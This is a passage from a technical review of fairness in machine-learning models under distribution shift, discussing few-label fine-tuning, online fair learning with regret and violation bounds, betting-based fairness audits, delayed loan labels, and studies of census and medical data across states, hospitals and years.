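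Training from scratch avoided the inherited bias but was much less accurate with few photographs. Wang and Russakovsky therefore kept the pretrained network and changed the mix of fine-tuning photographs. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and the model's FPR was 0.46 higher for men than for women. The table shows the effect of raising women's share in the fine-tuning data without changing the test data.

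| Women's share of positive examples | New photographs: AUC | New photographs: FPR gap | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Reweighting existing photographs helped less than collecting new ones, probably because it adds no new women to learn from. With only 128 photographs, the mix had to change more to reduce the gap. Changing the mix to correct the model is the opposite of importance weighting, because it makes the training data less like the target.

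A few well-chosen labels can improve accuracy substantially. Wang and Russakovsky tested how well a standard network recognised household objects around the world after fine-tuning on 128 photographs, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection. Raising that share to 20%, or about 13 more photographs, increased accuracy on the diverse collection from 8.4% to 21.7%. A network pretrained on more diverse images reached only 13.1% when the share was 10%.

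Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their findings and those of Salman and colleagues to the frozen layers. But freezing cannot explain the result of the test on women only, where the bias also remained after the whole network was retrained. Both sets of results suggest that the fine-tuning data must include the group whose treatment the designer wants to correct.

### Retraining the last layer under a fairness constraint

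Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) show in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* that adding a fairness penalty to a large network can fail on new data. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap was 0.000 on the training data and 0.499 on new photographs.

A network that classifies every training example correctly has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups. The penalty is then zero and no longer affects training, however unfair the network is on new people. Only 1% of the photographs showed blond men, and a large network can memorise them.

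Mao and colleagues instead trained the network normally, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with the penalty on a balanced set containing equal numbers from each combination of gender and hair colour. Each gap below is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Gap in training | Gap in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network with penalty | 91.4% | 0.000 | 0.499 |
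| Last layer only | 91.3% | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 90.8% | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| Last layer with penalty | 90.1% | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 89.2% | 0.031 | 0.107 |

Balancing and the penalty each helped, and they worked best together. On a second set of faces, where the task was to predict age, training the whole network with the penalty gave a test gap of 0.141 and an accuracy of 80.4%, while the combination gave a gap of 0.026 and an accuracy of 78.1%. The remaining gap of 0.107 on the first task is consistent with Salman and colleagues' finding that balanced data and a retrained last layer do not remove all bias.

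These experiments did not test the method with few labels. The balanced set for hair colour had 1,569 photographs per combination, including every blond man in the training and validation data. In a smaller preliminary test, which is closer to the problem of adaptation, Mao and colleagues cut the hair out of the photographs, placed it on a grey background, and retrained the last layer on 107 images per combination. Accuracy on the new images was 88% on average and 86% on the worst combination. The original network already represented hair colour so well that 428 labels were enough. However, this test used no fairness penalty, and removing the faces also removed most signs of gender.

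### Foundation models for tables

Lenders mostly have tabular data. Since 2025, researchers have studied fairness in tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very many tables, often synthetic. The user supplies labelled rows as context, and the model predicts labels for new rows without changing its weights. This makes it easy to adapt the model to a small labelled sample, but there is no training step in which to add a fairness penalty.

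Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested one such model, TabPFN, in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*. With 500 labelled examples from the Adult data, TabPFN had a lower average demographic parity gap than logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network.

This advantage disappeared when the 500 examples were unrepresentative, despite TabPFN's pretraining on millions of synthetic tables. In another test on Adult, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the women who worked long hours. TabPFN's demographic parity gap rose to 0.23, from 0.16 with an unbiased sample of the same size. The random forest's gap rose from 0.12 to 0.16, and it was just as accurate as TabPFN. Fine-tuning TabPFN left its figures unchanged to two decimal places.

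One remedy is to choose the context rows carefully. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) compared three ways of preparing the context for three models. The most reliable was to prefer people whose sensitive attribute is hard to predict from their other features, which consistently reduced the fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy.

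Another approach is to build fairness into the pretraining. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) describes FairTFM, which learns from synthetic tables in which a randomly chosen column serves as the sensitive attribute. Like LAFTR, it uses an adversary to push the network to hide that attribute. When the model is used, the designer marks the sensitive attribute in the labelled rows, but the model does not need it for new people.

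Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 prediction tasks from US census data, covering eight states, and on 12 other tasks. Compared with the strongest other tabular foundation model, it reduced fairness gaps by 32% to 75% and accuracy by 2% to 11%. The designer balances fairness against accuracy by choosing among versions pretrained with different penalties, and the few target labels that suffice to run the model may be too few to choose the right version.

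Missing group labels are a further problem for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *FairLLaVA* (2026) needs people's demographic attributes during fine-tuning, but not afterwards. For chest X-rays without these attributes, it proposes predicting them with a separate model. That model was trained on other X-ray collections and identified sex with an AUC of at least 0.95 on two new collections.

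### A fairness penalty with a handful of examples

Most of these penalties depend on averages within each combination of group and label, and some combinations may contain very few people. Suppose a model's true TPR is 0.8 in both groups, and the designer has five labelled repayers from each. The prediction for one person can change a group's estimated TPR by 0.2, and the estimated absolute gap between the groups averages about 0.19. A penalty based on these estimates would therefore push a fair model to correct a gap that exists only by chance.

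A model with a true gap of 0.2 can also show no gap among ten people, and a flexible model can remove an observed gap by changing its decision on one or two of them. Using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions makes the estimates smoother, but they still depend on which few people are in the sample. Schumann and colleagues found that the gap did not close when their fairness loss was computed on very few examples.

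The penalty is undefined when a sample contains nobody from the relevant combination of group and outcome. If that combination makes up a tenth of the population, a random sample of 10 people misses it 35% of the time. The designer can sample each group separately, but cannot do the same for outcomes without knowing in advance who will repay.

Fair-MAML's one-sided penalty is less sensitive to this noise because it always pushes the protected group's rate upwards, but it does not stop when the groups' rates are equal. Where the rates end up depends on the penalty's strength, γ, so the designer has to choose it well.

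Choosing a penalty's strength also takes labels, and comparing several strengths on the same labels causes the problem described earlier for testing several candidates. If five strengths all produce a true TPR gap of 0.1, and the designer measures each on 50 repayers per group with independent errors, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.04. *FairLLaVA* points out a similar problem with gaps between the best and worst of several groups, which vary widely because they depend on extreme values from small samples.

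## Labels that arrive as a stream: proofs and trials

A designer with only a few labels can often get more by waiting. A lender's loans, for example, fall due one after another, and each repayment or default can improve the model before the next decision. Researchers usually study this setting with a protocol called "test, then train", in which they have the model predict a case's label, check the prediction against the true label when it arrives, and then update the model with that label.

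The population can change while the labels are arriving. Barrainkua and colleagues describe concept shift as very common in online learning. For example, users of a recommender system can change their interests for reasons the system does not record.

### Regret and cumulative violation

Because the model keeps changing, a guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of decisions. For accuracy, the usual measure is regret over T rounds:

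regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best fixed rule

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed rule. But in a changing population, the best fixed rule can be poor. Suppose rule 1 misclassifies 10% of the first 500 applicants and 50% of the next 500, and rule 2 does the reverse. Either rule alone makes 300 mistakes, while switching from rule 1 to rule 2 halfway makes 100. A learner that makes 300 mistakes therefore has zero regret against the best fixed rule, but a regret of 200 against switching halfway. Another measure, strongly adaptive regret, is the largest ordinary regret over any stretch of a given length.

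For fairness, the corresponding measure is a running total:

cumulative violation = sum over rounds of (fairness gap − ε)

A typical theorem shows that this total grows no faster than √T. As T grows, the average violation per round therefore falls towards zero, but the longest possible unfair spell gets longer. Suppose a lender updates its model monthly for ten years, so T = 120, and the total is at most √120 ≈ 11. The average excess is then at most about 0.09 a month, but the gap could exceed the tolerance by 0.2 for 54 months in a row if it stayed at the tolerance in the other months. Over 10,000 rounds, the average excess is at most 0.01, but an excess of 0.2 could last for 500 rounds, which is a longer spell but a smaller share of the stream.

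Fair rounds can also cancel unfair ones, because a gap below ε counts as a negative violation. With ε = 0.05, a month with a gap of 0.25 adds 0.20 to the total, and a month with no gap subtracts 0.05. One month with a gap of 0.25 and four months with no gap therefore total zero, although the four fair months do not help the people refused in the unfair one.

Zhao, Chen and Thuraisingham (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning*, prove bounds of this kind for an algorithm called FFML. Its regret grows like log T and its cumulative violation like √(T log T). Like Fair-MAML, FFML learns starting weights that a few examples can adapt. After each new batch it retrains on samples from all the batches so far, and it also learns how heavily to penalise unfairness. Apart from a small correction, the penalty weight λ follows the rule

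λ ← λ + η × (gap − ε), but never below zero

With a step size η of 0.5 and ε = 0.05, a gap of 0.25 raises λ by 0.1, and a gap of zero lowers it by 0.025. The gap here is the difference between the groups' average scores, which is smoother than the difference between their acceptance rates.

To rule out long unfair spells, *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the total fairness violation over every stretch of τ rounds. The bound grows like (τ × T × log T)^¼. If we take the unstated constant to be 1 and T to be 10,000, the average excess is at most about 0.10 over any 1,000 rounds, but the limit rises to 0.55 over any 100 rounds, which is too loose to restrict much.

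The FairSAOML algorithm runs several learners, called experts, that update over stretches of the stream of different lengths. Experts with short stretches take larger steps and react more quickly than those with long ones. The algorithm weights the experts by their recent performance on a total that includes both loss and unfairness, so a change in either can shift the weights without a separate drift detector.

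Both proofs assume that the loss and the fairness function are smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The neural networks in the experiments do not satisfy this assumption, so the bounds do not apply to the results described below.

### How fair rules can produce an unfair record

Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, study a learner that chooses among rules that are each already fair. Staying fair is easy in a fixed population, because the learner can find the best rule and keep using it. They prove that in a changing population, a learner with low regret can still violate equalized odds.

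Their example translates easily into lending. One rule refuses everyone. The other is wrong about slightly more than 25% of repayers and the same share of defaulters, in both groups. Each rule therefore satisfies equalized odds. Now 8,000 applicants arrive in this order:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 1,000 repayers, 1,000 defaulters | 2,000 defaulters |
| Second half | 1,000 repayers, 1,000 defaulters | 2,000 repayers |

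In the first half, refusing everyone makes 1,000 mistakes and the other rule makes slightly more, so a learner with low regret must refuse nearly everyone. In the second half, refusing everyone would make 3,000 mistakes, so the learner must switch to the other rule. By the end it has accepted about 750 of group 1's 2,000 repayers and about 1,500 of group 2's 2,000. The true positive rates are therefore about 0.375 and 0.75, although both groups had the same size and base rate over the whole stream.

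In each round, this learner treated repayers from both groups alike. The gap arose because half of group 1's repayers applied while the learner was refusing everyone, and none of group 2's did. Adding up the gaps from each round would give a cumulative violation of zero, but the gap over the whole record is 0.375, so a designer has to decide which measure matters.

This learner ignored group membership, but Blum and colleagues show that using it does not solve the problem in general. If a quarter of applicants belong to the minority, any low-regret learner can end up with a TPR gap of about 0.32. Their proof makes the more pessimistic assumption that an adversary chooses each label after seeing how likely the learner is to accept. Real borrowers do not behave like this, and the result does not cover groups of equal size.

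Equal overall error rates are achievable. The method is to run a separate copy of a standard algorithm, multiplicative weights, for each group. The algorithm chooses rules at random in proportion to their weights, and after each round it updates

weight ← weight × (1 − η)^loss

With η = 0.1, a mistake reduces a rule's weight by 10%. Over a long stream, the algorithm does about as well as the best fixed rule, and no better. So if each rule has the same error rate in both groups, the algorithm's error rates in the two groups must also be nearly equal.

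A learner that adapts better can lose this guarantee, because adapting helps the group whose drift is easier to follow. Suppose the better rule keeps changing unpredictably for group 1 but changes only once for group 2. A learner that tracks changes will still be wrong on about half of group 1, but it will make almost no mistakes on group 2.

Equal error rates are also a weak criterion. Blum and colleagues give the example of a college that admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other. If half of each group is qualified, each group has an error rate of 50%.

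### Learning only from accepted applicants

These proofs assume that every label arrives, but a lender learns about repayment only from the loans it makes. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, study this case. They require that, with high probability, the FPR gap stays within a limit in every round, which rules out the long runs of unfair rounds that a cumulative bound allows.

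The algorithm begins by accepting everyone for roughly √T rounds. This is inaccurate but fair, since both groups have an FPR of 1. It then uses the labels to find classifiers, and random mixtures of two classifiers, whose FPR gap between the groups looks small enough. For the remaining rounds it chooses among these, mostly favouring accurate ones but sometimes deciding at random so that it keeps learning.

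The regret, measured against the most accurate classifier with a gap of at most γ, grows roughly like √T. The learner's own gap can exceed γ by an amount that shrinks like 1/T^¼. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the opening phase is 100 applicants and the extra gap is 0.10 when T is 10,000, compared with 1,000 applicants and 0.03 when T is a million. If 30% of applicants would repay, accepting the first 1,000 would lead to about 700 defaults.

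A longer opening phase allows a tighter fairness limit. Halving the extra gap roughly quadruples the regret, and Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in general. They construct two nearly identical populations and an accurate classifier that is fair in one but unfair in the other. Until the learner has enough labels to tell the populations apart, it can safely use only inaccurate rules, such as accepting everyone or refusing everyone.

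The analysis assumes a fixed population, and the fairness check uses only the opening sample. The check would remain valid under label shift within groups, because each classifier's FPR stays the same. It could become outdated under covariate or concept shift, and the lender would then have to accept everyone again to renew it.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A lender also needs to know when a model in use has become unfair. Repeating an ordinary test after every repayment produces too many false alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) provides a test that stays valid however often the lender checks the results.

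Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the model favours one group. To test equal opportunity, the gambler takes one repayer from each group at a time. If Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₂ are the model's decisions on them, the gambler's wealth changes by

wealth ← wealth × (1 + b × (Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₂))

The size of the bet, b, can depend only on earlier pairs. With b = 0.4, wealth rises by 40% if the model accepts only the group 1 repayer, falls by 40% if it accepts only the group 2 repayer, and otherwise stays the same. If the TPRs are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. A lender that raises the alarm at £20 therefore has at most that chance of ever raising a false alarm.

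If the TPRs are 0.8 and 0.6, the model accepts only the group 1 repayer in 32% of pairs and only the group 2 repayer in 12%. At b = 0.4, wealth reaches £20 after about 65 pairs. If the TPRs are 0.8 and 0.7, wealth takes about 225 pairs to reach £20, even with a well-chosen bet. The actual test takes somewhat longer, because it has to estimate the direction and size of the bet from the data.

To allow a tolerance ε, the gambler splits the money between two games, one for each direction of the difference, and subtracts ε from the difference each time. The test also works if the auditor samples some kinds of people more often than others, as long as the auditor knows the sampling rates and weights the results by them. For example, a lender could use the test this way if it gives loans to a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise reject. But large weights require smaller bets, so detection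 takes longer.

The same test can detect drift. Chugg and colleagues prove that if a gap opens and stays open, the test will eventually detect it, and that this takes about as many cases after the gap opens as it would if the gap had been there from the start. There is no such guarantee for a gap that opens and then closes, although the test will usually detect one that lasts long enough.

One experiment on US census data used a fair model for 400 rounds and then replaced it with an unfair one. Repeating an ordinary test without correction gave far too many false alarms. A corrected version was slower than the betting test, and under drift it too sometimes exceeded the intended false alarm rate, while the betting test stayed within that rate. The drift came from changing the model, and the population stayed the same.

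### Correcting the training data or the thresholds

The betting test only raises an alarm, so the lender still has to repair the model. In *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019) correct the data before the model learns from it. They divide the stream into chunks of 1,000 people and measure the gap in acceptance rates on each new chunk. If the gap exceeds a threshold, they change the chunk's labels or weights before training on it.

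Suppose a chunk contains 600 men, 180 of them with a positive label, and 400 women, 60 of them positive. The first correction, called massaging, changes the same number of labels in each group:

(180 × 400 − 60 × 600) / 1,000 = 36

One correction relabels 36 negative women as positive and 36 positive men as negative, choosing borderline cases, so that 24% of each group is positive. The other correction keeps the labels but changes how much each person counts. It gives each positive woman a weight of 1.6 and each positive man a weight of 0.8, with smaller adjustments for the negatives.

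Iosifidis and colleagues compare four ways of updating the model. It can train on every chunk or only on corrected ones, and after a violation it can keep its earlier training or start again. Models that train only on corrected chunks adapt more slowly to other changes in the population. The fairness check triggers the correction, and the underlying stream learner is responsible for adapting to drift. Some of these learners never forget old data, while others replace their outdated parts or use only the latest chunk.

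They set the threshold at zero, so the trigger is very sensitive to chance. Even if a model's true acceptance rates for men and women were equal, the measured gap would favour men in about half of all chunks. A model that restarts after each violation would therefore keep discarding its training needlessly.

Iosifidis and colleagues report low discrimination and good accuracy on two streams, one real and one artificial. The real stream was the Adult census records in file order. The gap in it varied between 15% and 25% from chunk to chunk, about as much as sampling error alone would produce around the overall figure of 19.45%. The artificial stream had 200,000 points whose positions moved at random times. Only the artificial stream tests adaptation to drift, and it does not test drift that affects one group alone, because all four combinations of group and label move together.

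*Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) finds that recent fair stream learners achieved fairness largely by rarely predicting the rarer class. If 5% of people are positive, a model that labels everyone negative is 95% accurate and has no gap in acceptance rates, TPRs or FPRs. The paper's learner, FABBOO, gives more weight to the rarer class during training and moves the decision boundary for the disadvantaged group when the model violates a chosen fairness criterion. It learned both classes while satisfying several fairness criteria, and predicted better than two other stream learners when one class was rare.

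Suppose the model accepts 32 of 40 recent repayers from group 1 and 12 of 20 from group 2. Moving the boundary means lowering group 2's threshold until four more of its repayers pass, which gives both groups a TPR of 0.8. The paper finds that FABBOO's fairness is directly connected to the window size, which is how much recent data the learner uses. A short window gives noisy rates, but a long one responds slowly. After a sudden change, a window of 2,000 people is still half old data when 1,000 new people have arrived.

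Decision trees can take fairness into account as they grow. FAHT, a tree for streams introduced by Zhang and Ntoutsi in 2019, chooses its splits partly by how much they reduce discrimination. FARF, a later method, uses an ensemble of adaptive trees, with a single setting that controls the balance between fairness and accuracy.

### Meta-learning on a sequence of populations

In the experiments on FFML and FairSAOML, each batch represents a new population. For FFML, Zhao and colleagues divided a bank's marketing records by date, the Adult data by country of birth, and the US crime data by state. The table compares FFML with a similar meta-learner that leaves out the sensitive attribute. The acceptance ratio is one group's acceptance rate divided by the other's, so 1 means demographic parity. All figures are for the last batch.

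| Data | Attribute left out: acceptance ratio | Attribute left out: accuracy | FFML: acceptance ratio | FFML: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.68 | 53.7% | 0.97 | 52.6% |
| Adult | 0.54 | 67.9% | 0.91 | 61.4% |
| Crime | 0.38 | 48.7% | 0.74 | 59.6% |

FFML was fairer on all three data sets, but its accuracy was low. A coin flip would have an acceptance ratio of 1 and an accuracy of 50%, which is close to FFML's result on the bank data. The crime result is more encouraging because both fairness and accuracy improved.

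Zhao and colleagues tested FairSAOML on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2009 and 2010, with race as the sensitive attribute. They placed 32 batches from each of three boroughs one after another, for example Brooklyn, then Manhattan, then Staten Island. A second test used film ratings, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They joined three copies of the data and reversed the sign of every other feature in the middle copy.

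By the last few rounds, FairSAOML's ratios for demographic parity and equalized odds were both above 0.8, and it was more accurate than most of the alternatives. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024), a follow-up, reports that the method does not always lead in the first environment but adapts better after a change. Two competing methods designed for changing environments tracked only accuracy and did not handle unfairness effectively when the environment shifted.

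The proof guarantees little for experiments this short. With 96 rounds in total, 32 per borough, and the constant again set to 1, the bound would allow an average excess of 0.34 across a borough's batches.

### How much of the drift is real

Few of these streams show a population changing over time.

| Work | Data | What changes during the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Iosifidis and colleagues | Adult census records | Nothing known, since the order is that of the file |
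| | Artificial points | Positions move at random times |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | Bank dates, countries, US states | The batches come in random order |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2022 | New York police stops | One borough replaces another |
| | Film ratings | The researchers reverse the features |
| Chugg and colleagues | US census records | An unfair model replaces a fair one |

The bank's records had real dates, from April to December 2013, but shuffling them removed any trend over time. The differences between countries, states and boroughs are real, but the sequence is artificial, since police would not normally use a model in Brooklyn for a year and then move it to Manhattan. The police records also have the selective labels that Kallus and Zhou studied.

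Artificial changes are still useful because researchers know when they happen and can measure how quickly a method responds. But sudden changes are easier to detect than gradual ones, and real drift may affect the groups at different times. Blum and colleagues' example shows that such differences in timing alone can create a gap.

### Labels that take years

All the learners described here update soon after each decision. Iosifidis and colleagues explicitly assume that labels become available shortly after people arrive. This assumption fails for a two-year loan, because the lender cannot be sure that a borrower has repaid until two years later.

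Suppose the lender collects a random labelled sample with 20 repayers per group each month, and the TPRs change to 0.8 and 0.6. If labels arrived immediately, the betting test would need about 65 pairs, which would take between three and four months to collect. With two-year loans, the alarm comes after about 27 months, and the population may have changed again by then.

A designer can adapt these learners to a fixed delay by running several copies in turn. With monthly updates and a 24-month delay, 25 copies are enough, because each copy receives its labels before it has to decide again. But each copy then learns from only one month in 25. If a single learner's cumulative violation is at most √T, the bound for all 25 copies over ten years is

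25 × √(120 / 25) ≈ 55

That is five times the limit of 11 without a delay, and it allows an average excess of 0.46 a month.

Defaults also become known before repayments, which can bias the labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 two-year loans will default, half of them in the first year. After one year the lender has 150 final labels, all defaults. If it trains only on final labels, it will conclude that nobody repays. If it counts every open loan as repaid, it will mislabel 150 future defaulters. When one group tends to default later than the other, counting open loans as repaid makes that group look safer than it is.

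The lender can still monitor demographic parity while it waits, and it can estimate error rates from older labels with the weighting and base-rate methods described earlier.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) tests yearly updating on a data set built to resemble lending from 2015 to 2024, with a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021. The default rate rises from about 15% to over 23%. Each model trains on all earlier years and predicts the next year's defaults. The demographic parity gap between racial groups ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03 and was largest during the recession. A recalibration step that adjusts decisions separately for each group reduced the gap by 0.026 on average (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.035).

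These gaps are small partly because the models predicted very few defaults. Their F1 score, which combines the share of defaulters a model flags with the share of flagged borrowers who default, was generally below 0.07. If half the flagged borrowers defaulted, a model with a score of 0.07 would flag about 4% of defaulters and only 1.5% of all borrowers. It could flag 0.5% of one group and 2.5% of another, a fivefold difference, and the gap would be only 0.02.

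John also reports that recalibration left the AUC unchanged, between 0.63 and 0.66. But AUC depends only on how the model ranks people, so changing the groups' thresholds cannot affect it, even if the new decisions are less accurate. Training on all earlier years also assumes that the lender knows how last year's loans turned out. With two-year loans, many of those loans would still be open.

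## Studies of real changes of place and time

John simulated the recession in the credit study, and most of the earlier experiments also used simulated shifts. Other researchers have compared populations that already differed, such as two states, two hospitals or two periods at one hospital. They train a classifier on one population and use recorded labels from the other to measure how its accuracy and fairness change. Such data are not guaranteed to satisfy covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption an adaptation method needs.

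### Income classifiers in other states and later years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) assembles data from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey of US households. The data cover every state and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. One task is to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000, and the 2018 data for it include 1.66 million people.

"Retiring Adult" proposes replacements for Adult, the 1994 census extract used in many of the experiments described earlier. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A standard model is 92.7% accurate on women in Adult, but predicting that every woman earns less than $50,000 would be right about 89% of the time. Conclusions about fairness methods also depend on the income cut-off. In a reconstruction of Adult, enforcing demographic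 parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

Ding and colleagues trained sets of decision trees on data from one state and tested them on the other 49. One version used a separate threshold for each racial group, set to equalise acceptance rates in the training state. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap varied substantially from state to state, sometimes improving and sometimes getting worse, and the version with separate thresholds could lose parity in a new state.

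Unlabelled records from the new state would have revealed all these losses, since demographic parity does not depend on true labels. An and colleagues' Californian classifier, which did learn from unlabelled records, became fairer between men and women in most other states.

Parity was more stable over time. A classifier trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its demographic parity gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness step. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open. One possible reason is that wages rose while the cut-off stayed at $50,000, so more people with the same jobs and education counted as high earners. This would make the old predictions less accurate without changing whom the model accepts. The gap in true positive rates also stayed roughly constant, although this explanation does not imply that it would.

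Chen and colleagues' results for single states are less reassuring. When they applied classifiers trained on a state's 2014 data to its 2018 data, the demographic parity gap could grow while accuracy fell. A national figure can hide such changes if the gap widens in some states and narrows in others.

Ding and colleagues also compared one national classifier with separate classifiers for each state. The table gives national results for both approaches. The gap is the white acceptance rate minus the Black acceptance rate, in percentage points. LFR is an early method that learns a fair representation.

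| Fairness step | National classifier: accuracy | National classifier: gap | State classifiers: accuracy | State classifiers: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Group thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Local training raised accuracy by about a point and helped LFR reduce the gap. But the average state has data on about 33,000 people, so the comparison supports retraining when labels are plentiful and gives little evidence about adapting with a few hundred.

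Equalising rates within each state does not guarantee equal rates nationally. Suppose the classifier in one state accepts 50% of both groups and the classifier in another accepts 30% of both. If 80% of group 1 lives in the first state and 80% of group 2 in the second, the national rates are 46% for group 1 and 34% for group 2. This effect was small in the census data, but a lender still has to decide whether its rule should be fair within each market or across all of them.

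Fairness training on source data may also achieve little in other populations. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on Californian data to predict who has public health insurance and tested them on eight states. Three standard fairness methods behaved almost exactly like an ordinary classifier in every state. The paper's own method, which uses no target data, had the best ratio between the sexes' error rates in all eight. It predicted less well in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people have this insurance.

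Taturyan and colleagues included Shifty in their test of a Californian income classifier on 11 other states. Shifty had the lowest unfairness of the methods they compared, but its prediction rates were the furthest from the intended level. It also lost a lot of accuracy, which it had not done on Giguere and colleagues' resampled census data.

### What kind of shift separates the states

Chen and colleagues tested for shift by comparing each variable's distribution given the other variables. Between states, race had a shift score of 0.255, weekly hours 0.036 and the income label 0.0001, which led them to assume covariate shift. Over time within a state, the label scored 0.1 and every feature less than 0.01, and they assumed label shift. The high label score could also indicate concept shift, because the test compares the label's distribution given the features.

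Later work found more concept shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. For example, New York and South Dakota differ both in their mix of people and in how income depends on people's features.

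*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) tests prediction sets that should contain the true label for 80% of people. Sets calibrated on data from New York covered less than 80% of people in South Dakota. Importance weights reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it, as would be expected if covariate shift were only part of the difference between the states.

Base rates estimated from another state's data can be wrong too. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses income labels from one state to estimate the share of people in another who earn over $50,000. Existing estimators had large errors for targets such as Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. The paper's method was more accurate, but its confidence intervals missed the true share too often for California, New York and Tennessee. If an adaptation method used such an estimate to set thresholds, the error would carry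 over into them.

Whether a shift counts as concept shift also depends on which features the data include. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) trains a model to predict employment on data from West Virginia and applies it to Maryland, deliberately leaving out education. Marylanders tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same remaining features have different chances of having a job in the two states. This appears as concept shift. Recording education would remove this part of the concept shift, and may cost less than collecting enough labelled data from Maryland to train a new model.

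### A skin model in Colombia and Australia

Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and the illnesses they treat. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service. The network sorts cases into 26 skin conditions and an "other" category, using photographs and the patient's age and sex. They tested it on new US patients, on 1,843 cases from Colombia, and on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the true condition was among the network's three most likely answers.

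| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

Schrouff and colleagues compared accuracy instead of true or false positive rates because there were 27 possible answers. The largest accuracy gap between adult age groups was 1 percentage point in the source, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. The gap between men and women stayed below 3 points in all three. The Colombian age gap is between 226 patients aged 65 or over and 314 under 30, so its margin of sampling error is about 7 points either way.

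To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph and tested each variable in turn. For example, they weighted the cases to give both countries the same mix of ages and sexes, then checked whether each condition was still equally common. In Colombia, patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after this weighting, and photographs of patients with the same condition, age and sex also differed. The last finding rules out label shift within groups. They conclude that the change met none of the requirements known to preserve fairness.

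Differences in which conditions people had do not fully explain the age gap. For moles alone, accuracy differed between age groups by 24 points in the US and 39 points in Australia and New Zealand, although some of these subgroups were small.

Schrouff and colleagues also added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the training data, roughly doubling it, and tested again on Colombia. Overall accuracy in Colombia came closer to accuracy on the training populations, but the model was no fairer there. The age gap, measured this time by the model's first answer alone, was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the model trained only on US cases. Schrouff and colleagues did not test adapting the model with Colombian labels.

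### From general to cardiac intensive care

In their second study, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units at the same hospital. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the pattern across age groups differed. For patients aged 45 to 64, accuracy was about average in the general units and 3.5 points above average in the cardiac units.

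They then adjusted the model's outputs so that it satisfied equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

| | General units: before | General units: after | Cardiac units: before | Cardiac units: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups (points) | 7 | 0.8 | 7 | 11.4 |
| Equalized odds gap | not separately reported | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The adjustment almost eliminated the gap in the source but tripled it in the target. A similar adjustment for demographic parity raised the cardiac gap slightly, from 0.066 to 0.078. A plausible reason is that the correction was tailored to differences in errors between age groups that the cardiac patients did not share.

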